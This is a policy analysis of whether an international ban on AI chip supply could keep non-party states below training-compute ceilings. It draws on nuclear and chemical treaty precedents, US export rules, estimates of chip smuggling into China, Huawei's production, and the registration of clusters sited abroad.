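Scher and colleagues present Article III.2 of the NPT as a precedent for their ban. They summarise it as an agreement by nuclear-weapon states not to provide nuclear material or the equipment for processing it. But the clause binds all parties, and it allows them to supply a state without nuclear weapons if the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The original rule therefore did not ban exports to non-members. India, Pakistan and Israel could import a reactor if they accepted inspections of that reactor and its fuel, even if they kept inspectors out of their other facilities.

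India's 1974 test of a nuclear device showed the weakness of supplying goods on trust. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules but is not a treaty. In 1992 the group agreed that, except for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, it would sell major nuclear goods only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This rule is the closest nuclear equivalent to Belfield's proposal, because it sets conditions on the whole country instead of the particular goods.

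In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India at the urging of the United States. India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, separate its civilian and military programmes, and put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. In return it could buy nuclear fuel and reactors, though it remained outside the NPT and kept its weapons. All 45 members of the group had to agree, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for a time before giving way under American pressure.

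China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. China argued that an agreement made before it joined already covered the new reactors. The United States and China, the two powers that would run the MIRI agreement, have therefore each found a way to supply a friendly country outside the NPT.

A presumption of denial leaves room for a bargain like India's. A large state with a valuable market could offer to register its commercial data centres, keep its military ones closed and ask for chips in return. The United States and China could each veto exceptions for the other's friends, but they might also trade exceptions. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, such a bargain would fail at once, because a single closed cluster of 390 H100s could exceed the ceiling in a month. Exceeding a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP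 in that time would take a much larger military programme.

### Graded rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and today only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, each with its own rules on sales to non-members.

| List | Example | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
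| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | Banned from the start |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, apart from some weak mixtures |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used on a large scale in plastics | Allowed with a certificate from the buyer's government |

The certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals must state the quantity, the purpose and the final users. The buyer's government must also promise not to use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on to another country. This rule would suit the ordinary advanced chips in Article VI, because the draft requires authorisation for them but sets no standard. A government could import phone processors if it certified who would receive them and promised not to use them for large AI training runs. The promise would be hard to check, but ordinary processors are poorly suited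 to such runs.

AI chips resemble the Schedule 2 chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have many legitimate uses but can also contribute directly to what the agreement prohibits. The convention delayed its ban on selling these chemicals to non-parties for three years to give traders and governments time to adjust, but a similar delay for AI chips would give non-parties three years to stockpile them. The MIRI draft has no such delay, so its ban would start when the agreement did, and some states would lose access to chips before their parliaments had voted on whether to join.

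### US controls on advanced chips

The United States already applies much of what Article VI proposes, mainly against China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which manages export controls within the Commerce Department, says its October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make them. A December 2024 rule added controls on HBM, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. These controls cover all three chokepoints in the table above.

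Some checks already start at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires companies that fabricate and package chips to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has been approved or there is enough evidence to the contrary. This makes it harder for a restricted company to order AI chips under a false description. The rule does not track each chip until installation, as the MIRI draft would.

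The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States came to a worldwide system. It divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands | Few limits |
| Middle | Most other countries | A limit per country equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
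| Bottom | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Effectively barred |

All the supplier states discussed above except China were in the top tier. The limit for the middle tier was meant to preserve an American lead and would have done little to protect a fixed ceiling on training. A country with 50,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about six hours and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in just over three weeks.

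The rule did not last long enough to show whether it would work. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed it. The repeal removed the country tiers and a programme that let approved data centres import chips more easily, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

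Before the November rule, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere that are headquartered in China or another state under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Exporters don't need a licence to sell to American-owned companies in these five countries if they report the sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, except in deals that involve only preapproved companies. Other provisions cover data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

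The rule also makes the factory checks stricter. Chip designers can qualify for one of the two easier routes only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in countries on certain US lists. Israel is not on those lists, so Israeli designers that have not already been approved face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. The rule names Taiwan separately from the groups of countries, which shows that a domestic export rule can include Taiwan without deciding whether it is a state.

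The November rule keeps a provision that applies US licensing worldwide to certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology or software, so the United States could enforce much of a supply ban even if some suppliers hesitated to join. But Washington now bases its restrictions on countries' ties to China, their security relations with the United States and the risk of diversion, not on whether they limit AI training. If Malaysia joined an agreement like MIRI's, American law would still require a licence for sales there until Washington changed it.

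A single government can also change its rules quickly. The United States announced a worldwide system of chip export controls in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, before companies had to comply with most of it. Parties to an agreement would find it harder to reverse a common ban, although they would face the same complaints from chip companies and from countries that lost access.

### A US bill that would tie exports to foreign laws

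In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building AI data centres in the United States. Section 4 of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill sets out for the United States.

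Those laws would require the government to approve AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and share the wealth from AI with the public. They would also bar new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment, and let local communities reject them. The bill does not require international inspections or limits on training, so a country could meet every condition and still allow a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

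The ban would begin on the day the bill became law, and the section contains no waiver. Since few if any countries have laws like these, the United States would initially have to stop supplying AI hardware to nearly every country, including the allies that supply its chip industry. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress.

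## Smuggling and home-made chips

A state that cannot buy AI chips openly may smuggle them, make its own or keep using the ones it has. The US controls on China are the best available test of how many chips would get past a supply ban, but they are not a complete ban. As of September 2026, the United States barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips but allowed sales of the H20 and the faster H200 case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. China also discourages its companies from buying American chips, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Under a complete ban, buyers would have more reason to smuggle, and a government outside the agreement would be unlikely to discourage them.

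### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and about 3 percent of the world's.

The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases account for almost 90% of this total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that passed them on to China. The second involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI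 counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

The true total could be higher or lower than 282,000. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers there. But investigators also miss cases, so Epoch AI adjusts in both directions:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

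The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 141,000 of the alleged chips (half of them) reached China, the total smuggled would be 1.4 million at a 10 percent detection rate and about 176,000 at 80 percent.

Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from the Chinese side, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers obtained without a reseller. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Epoch AI combines the two estimates.

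The second method follows earlier work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 (range: 10,000 to several hundred thousand). Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. The estimates differ more in computing capacity, with 103,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier one and 159,000 in Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models. The estimates share a method and many of the same press reports, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

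Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although they consider the data patchy and probably unreliable.

### Customs records and cases from 2026

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. Epoch AI's September 2026 customs comparison, described earlier, found that China's recorded server imports from Malaysia exceeded Malaysia's recorded exports by $3.2 billion. At the price per unit of computing capacity in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median estimate for all smuggling. But some servers contain no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as when goods pass through a third port.

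Authorities have intercepted far less than the gap in the trade figures. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with AI chips, worth about $12 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked the shipment to a group behind at least five smuggling attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that seizures from this group total just over $25 million, less than 1 percent of the gap.

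Public records also capture only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

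The allegations about Megaspeed have grown since Epoch AI made its estimate. The Information alleged that a network including the company moved around 240,000 chips into China, but Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If each chip were equivalent to an H100 and the 240,000 replaced Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed, the alleged total would rise to about 410,000 H100-equivalents, still below the median estimate.

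Reuters separately examined 110 contracts, orders and financing agreements involving Megaspeed, worth $13.3 billion. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* reports that the documents do not prove that any equipment illegally reached China. Megaspeed has denied breaking the law. The United States put the company on its trade restriction list on 23 November 2026. Nvidia says it had already cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company kept importing Nvidia chips.

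A smaller case shows how little hardware a low compute ceiling allows. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and a promise not to resell. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, the rack could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 65 days.

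An agreement could close some of these gaps if the transit states joined. Singapore prosecutes fraud in chip sales but does not enforce unilateral US export controls. If it joined, it would have to enforce the common ban. Smugglers could then move to other countries. Under the US rule of November 2026, the Commerce Secretary can respond by adding countries to the list of diversion risks, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

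### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s.

Huawei's main constraint in making chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, it stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks, the kind of stockpiling before a ban that Barnett warned about. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make that year, half will use a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

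With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. That is about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to approach 100 million. Huawei could make about 11 million if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, but Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible. For 2030, an optimistic calculation gives 12 to 18 million from Chinese memory.

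Slow processors are a further constraint. Without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, Chinese factories will probably not get beyond 5-nanometre-class processes this decade. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

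Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts faster progress, with China's AI processors breaking free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028 and its advanced memory in 2028. It cites Huawei's revenue from AI processors, which it says rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei expects $12 billion for all of 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. These figures show strong demand, but revenue is a poor measure of computing capacity, especially when customers have few other suppliers.

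Huawei might also compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. A forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, argues that Huawei's system of 384 linked chips could support training systems that rival those built on Nvidia hardware within one to three years, if cost is not a constraint and everything works. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Huawei "has got China covered" if US controls continue, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?*. Huang has an interest in loosening these controls, because they keep Nvidia out of the Chinese market.

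The disagreement over Nvidia's lead hardly matters for a fixed training ceiling. Under the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. A cluster of Huawei chips would probably take longer because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But at a third of the assumed utilisation, the run would still take only five weeks. A supply ban can therefore keep China far behind the leading developers and still leave it able to exceed all of the proposed ceilings.

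### Which other states could make AI chips

Few other states could make AI chips in large numbers, and most of those that could are suppliers that a ban already needs as members. South Korea has the strongest position outside Taiwan and the United States because its companies make both advanced processors and HBM, but it would still need foreign machines and parts. Ireland and Israel have advanced Intel factories, but these depend on the American company, which parties could order to stop supplying them.

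The plans of the Japanese company Rapidus suggest that a new entrant needs at least five years to mass-produce advanced chips, even with full foreign cooperation. Rapidus was founded in 2022 and planned to begin mass production in 2027, using technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML. That target was ambitious even for a rich country with an established chip industry.

China's experience is the best guide to how long a country would take to develop advanced chipmaking without that help. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, started in 2000 and took about two decades to reach the 7-nanometre class, relying on foreign machines. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. India and Russia are much further behind in manufacturing, so neither is likely to make competitive AI chips on its own within ten years.

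However, a state could break a low ceiling with older technology. Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip from 2017, performs 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50 percent utilisation, about 6,200 of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. But even 12-nanometre factories are mostly in China and the supplier states, and a new one would need imported equipment.

### Chips installed before an agreement

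The chips that a holdout already has when a supply ban begins become commercially outdated before they wear out. Cloud companies typically write off servers over about five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so old chips lose commercial value faster than their rated speed suggests.

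A government that wants to complete a prohibited run can ignore this loss of value. The smuggling routes that C4ADS traced between 2022 and 2025 still carried the A100, introduced in 2020, among other chips.

Physical wear is harder to estimate, because there is little public data on how AI chips fail over many years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, problems with the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If each of these problems had permanently disabled a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have been lost each year. Engineers can fix many such faults, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower for chips in their first years, but older chips may fail more often.

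The next table applies this rate to a holdout that starts with 10,000 H100s and can never replace one.

| Years after the ban | Working chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 3 | 7,500 | 37 hours | 5 months |
| 5 | 6,200 | 45 hours | 6 months |
| 10 | 3,900 | 3 days | 10 months |

The last row assumes that the holdout can also keep its networking and cooling equipment working, perhaps with parts from broken machines. Better algorithms could more than offset the wear. With the threefold yearly gain used earlier and 9 percent of the chips failing each year, the holdout could do 2.7 times as much useful training each year as the year before. To prevent this, parties would have to keep the holdout from learning about the improvements or making its own.

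### Location checks on chips

Grunewald and Fist propose that designers build location checks into chips. The United States could then require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition for importing more.

A chip's response time to a trusted server limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

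maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where its owner claims, but a slow or missing reply does not show where the chip went.

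In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could report a chip's location, but the software is optional, so it is of little use against owners who want to hide their chips. In the Shanghai case, Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers about a year after delivery, and financing documents linked it to the data centre. On the day Gigabyte announced this, Malaysia's trade minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. A mandatory location check could have revealed the missing rack much earlier.

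Such a check also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could answer the check from a different location. Even a secure check can only alert the parties. They could then stop selling to the owner, but a holdout that already had enough chips would lose little. Location checks are therefore more useful for stopping repeated diversion through party states than for controlling chips that have already left them. They would not cover chips that a holdout made itself.

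### What the Chinese case implies for smaller states

China is an unusually capable target of chip restrictions. It has rich technology companies, a large market for smuggled chips and its own chip industry. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside the country. Few other holdouts could smuggle chips on the same scale, and almost none could make their own instead.

But a smaller state needs far fewer chips to exceed a low ceiling. The table treats the chips in each case as one cluster and uses the earlier assumptions about H100s.

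| Case | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack found in Shanghai | about 180 | 65 days | 178 years |
| One reported order for a customer in China | 2,400 | 5 days | 13 years |
| Reported shipments to Russia | about 9,000 | 31 hours | 3.6 years |
| Median estimate of all smuggling into China | 660,000 | 26 minutes | 18 days |

The best evidence about a smaller target comes from Russia. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months, despite US sanctions. The table assumes each chip equals one H100. This is a single case, and Russia is still a large state with an experienced intelligence service and trading partners that do not enforce the sanctions.

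A large holdout could also supply smaller ones. Chinese exporters shipped more than $570 million worth of US chips of all kinds to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021, according to customs data that Grunewald and Fist cite. China could close this route if it joined an agreement and enforced it, but if it stayed outside, smaller holdouts would have a neighbour or trading partner with both smuggled and home-made chips.

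Parties could also enforce a ban more strictly than the United States has so far. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. More inspectors and a shared register of serial numbers would probably make large diversions like the alleged Supermicro scheme harder to sustain. But parties would have to intercept almost every shipment to protect a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, since 390 H100s could break it in a month, and that is less than 0.1 percent of the estimated flow into China. Far more chips could leak without breaking a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a supply ban could probably keep most small states below it for several years.

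## Clusters owned in one state and sited in another

Chips from party states can serve a non-party even without smuggling. Companies openly build large clusters abroad and rent out chips at home to foreign customers. A cluster's owner, site and users may be in three different countries, so a registry needs a rule for assigning it to a state.

Under territorial registration, each party declares the clusters on its soil. Under ownership-based registration, it declares the clusters its companies own, wherever they are.

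| Owner's home state | Site | Territorial registry | Ownership-based registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | Listed | Listed |
| Party | Non-party | Missing | Listed |
| Non-party | Party | Listed | Missing |
| Non-party | Non-party | Missing | Missing |

### What the MIRI draft covers

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to register the clusters "within their jurisdiction". A state's jurisdiction covers its territory, but many states also apply some of their laws to their own companies abroad. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests the two terms have different meanings. The United States could therefore read Article V as covering an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi.

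The territorial reading is more natural because the rest of Article V works only for clusters in a state's own territory. Inspectors must have physical access to each cluster, for example by being able to reach it within 12 hours from an international airport. A government can order one of its companies to hand over a list of chips, but it cannot admit inspectors to another country.

Other articles apply more broadly. Article IV forbids each party to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training ceiling, which arguably covers its companies' foreign operations. Article VIII forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. If only the third state were a non-party, it would have no duty to act,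 but the other two would still have to stop the company and the employee.

These articles ban activities but don't require a list of the chips that could be used for them. Article VI would stop most new shipments, because its presumption of denial probably covers a company's foreign subsidiaries too. The gap therefore mainly concerns chips that were already abroad when the agreement took effect.

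### The Gulf campuses

The largest example is the campus that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building with American companies. The UAE might well join a US-led agreement, but if it did not, a registry based on territory would omit the campus.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the planned size as 5 gigawatts, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. That phase, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The table converts power into computing capacity using Colossus 2's efficiency of about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and treats each stage as one cluster.

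| Stage | Power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 200 megawatts | 235,000 | 72 minutes | 50 days |
| First phase | 1 gigawatt | 1.2 million | 14 minutes | 10 days |
| Full plan | 5 gigawatts | 5.9 million | 3 minutes | 2 days |

The full project may no longer be built on a single campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and officials have since considered spreading the project across the country and putting some of it underground. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. Smaller or buried sites would be harder for parties to an agreement to monitor by satellite.

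Ownership at the campus is mixed. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese company SoftBank. An ownership-based registry would list any chips Oracle owned there but omit G42's, even if both were on the same network.

A company's nationality can also change. A US rule of July 2026 lets G42 and Core42, another Emirati computing company, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). After that date, they must apply through a separate process unless they have become US companies, but the rule does not define how a company becomes one. If a new parent company were enough, chips could enter or leave an ownership-based registry without moving.

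The July rule also exempted eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, from licensing for their projects in the UAE. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the permission followed Emirati help in the American military campaign in the region. The UAE licence requirement described earlier followed in November.

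In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. These conditions protect American interests but do not cap training runs.

In November 2025 the Saudi state-owned company Humain and the American company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. That month the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

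### Renting chips in a party state

In the reverse case, a customer in a non-party state rents chips in a party state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a sales ban does not prevent this, but note that the agreement's technical body would already be monitoring the chips. A customer who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would need the same approval as a developer in the host state.

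Monitoring rented chips does not stop a customer from moving permitted work onto them to free its own chips for a forbidden run. Suppose a holdout has 10,000 H100s and needs half of them to serve chatbot users. The other 5,000 would need 23 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the holdout moved the chatbots to rented chips, where inspectors would find only permitted work, all 10,000 of its own chips could complete the run in 12 days.

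The draft's commentary suggests that parties could also ban non-parties from renting chips, or even from using AI models over the internet. This would prevent the substitution but give non-parties more reason to acquire their own chips. Parties can observe and switch off rented chips, but not chips in a non-party's own data centre. Monitored renting therefore seems safer than a ban for states with few chips, while a ban makes more sense against a holdout that already has a large cluster.

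### US rules on remote access in late 2026

Chinese companies are the best-documented customers of this kind, although China would be a founding party under the MIRI draft. Since October 2023 the United States has barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly state whether renting out the chips' computing power counted as such an export. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the use of these chips abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

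The November 2026 rule restricts renting by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in another state under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

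This limit would help enforce a high ceiling on training compute but not a low one. A customer with 750 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days, while a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 43 years. Data centres that share work count together towards the limit, so a customer could not simply divide one large run among several sites.

Shortly before the rule, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Their immediate concern was the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department more power over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* (2026).

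The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export controls did not cover computing services. The bureau had also supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now says the 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals. An agreement that relied on similar controls would need clearer authority in each party's law.

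### Registering clusters by owner

An agreement could cover these clusters by requiring parties to register those their companies own abroad as well as those on their territory. Older treaties also extend obligations beyond a party's territory. The NPT applies inspections to peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, "or carried out under its control anywhere". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy chemical weapons they own or possess, and any located in places under their jurisdiction or control.

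The owner's home government would enforce the duty, for example by fining a company that omitted a site. The technical body could compare declarations with sales records and use serial numbers to remove duplicates when two parties declared the same cluster. The duty should also cover operators and large tenants, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips.

Under this duty, parties would learn where the chips were, but not how they were being used. A company could invite inspectors to its site in a non-party state, but the host government could refuse them visas. The duty would also not cover G42's chips in the UAE unless an American partner operated or rented them.

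### Attaching conditions to exports

Conditions on chip exports could also cover local owners. Parties could exempt a site from the presumption of denial if its owner agreed to register it, admit inspectors and report changes in its use. The host state would have to let the inspectors in but would not have to join the agreement.

The exporting state would enforce these conditions. The November rule shows how they could still apply to a chip after its sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre that later begins to provide restricted access needs American authorisation, even for chips already installed. For sales made without a licence, the exporter must tell the buyer about this requirement in advance.

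The US government's main leverage over a foreign operator is the threat to withhold future chips. This threat works on a company that wants to expand, but a state that already has enough chips for one forbidden training run might accept losing future supply. The US government can also change its conditions quickly, as it did for the UAE between July and November.

### Checking cloud customers

Cloud providers could check who their customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing they use. The state where a provider operates would enforce these checks, so parties could impose them on every provider in their territory. Parties could also require their own companies to carry out the same checks abroad, unless the host state forbade it.

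*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours, without needing to see the customer's data or code, and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. On an H100 at the utilisation assumed earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. If the warning came at half that amount, a customer who split the work evenly among ten providers would use about 28,100 chip-hours at each and not trigger it. To detect this, the technical body would need to combine the providers' totals, and even then a customer could use providers outside the agreement.

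Customers look for chips in other jurisdictions. The US government has alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and Moonshot reportedly sought access through Europe too, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* (2026). Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The rule limits the share of chips rented out but not their number, so an operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours.

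Governments are also beginning to ask for more information. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let American providers voluntarily report suspicious customers, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would give Malaysia much of the information needed for a territorial registry before any agreement existed.

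### If the host state seizes the site

A host state could take over a foreign company's cluster and ignore the owner's promises. International law generally allows a state to nationalise foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation. The owner could sue if the state did not pay, but the case would take years, and the UAE campus could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 72 minutes with its first 200 megawatts of capacity.

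A state that seized a foreign-owned cluster could keep it running for some time without the owner's support, if it had people able to operate it. Russia did something similar with leased aircraft in 2022. After Western sanctions, its airlines kept more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft worth about $10 billion, and most kept flying even though manufacturers had stopped supplying parts.

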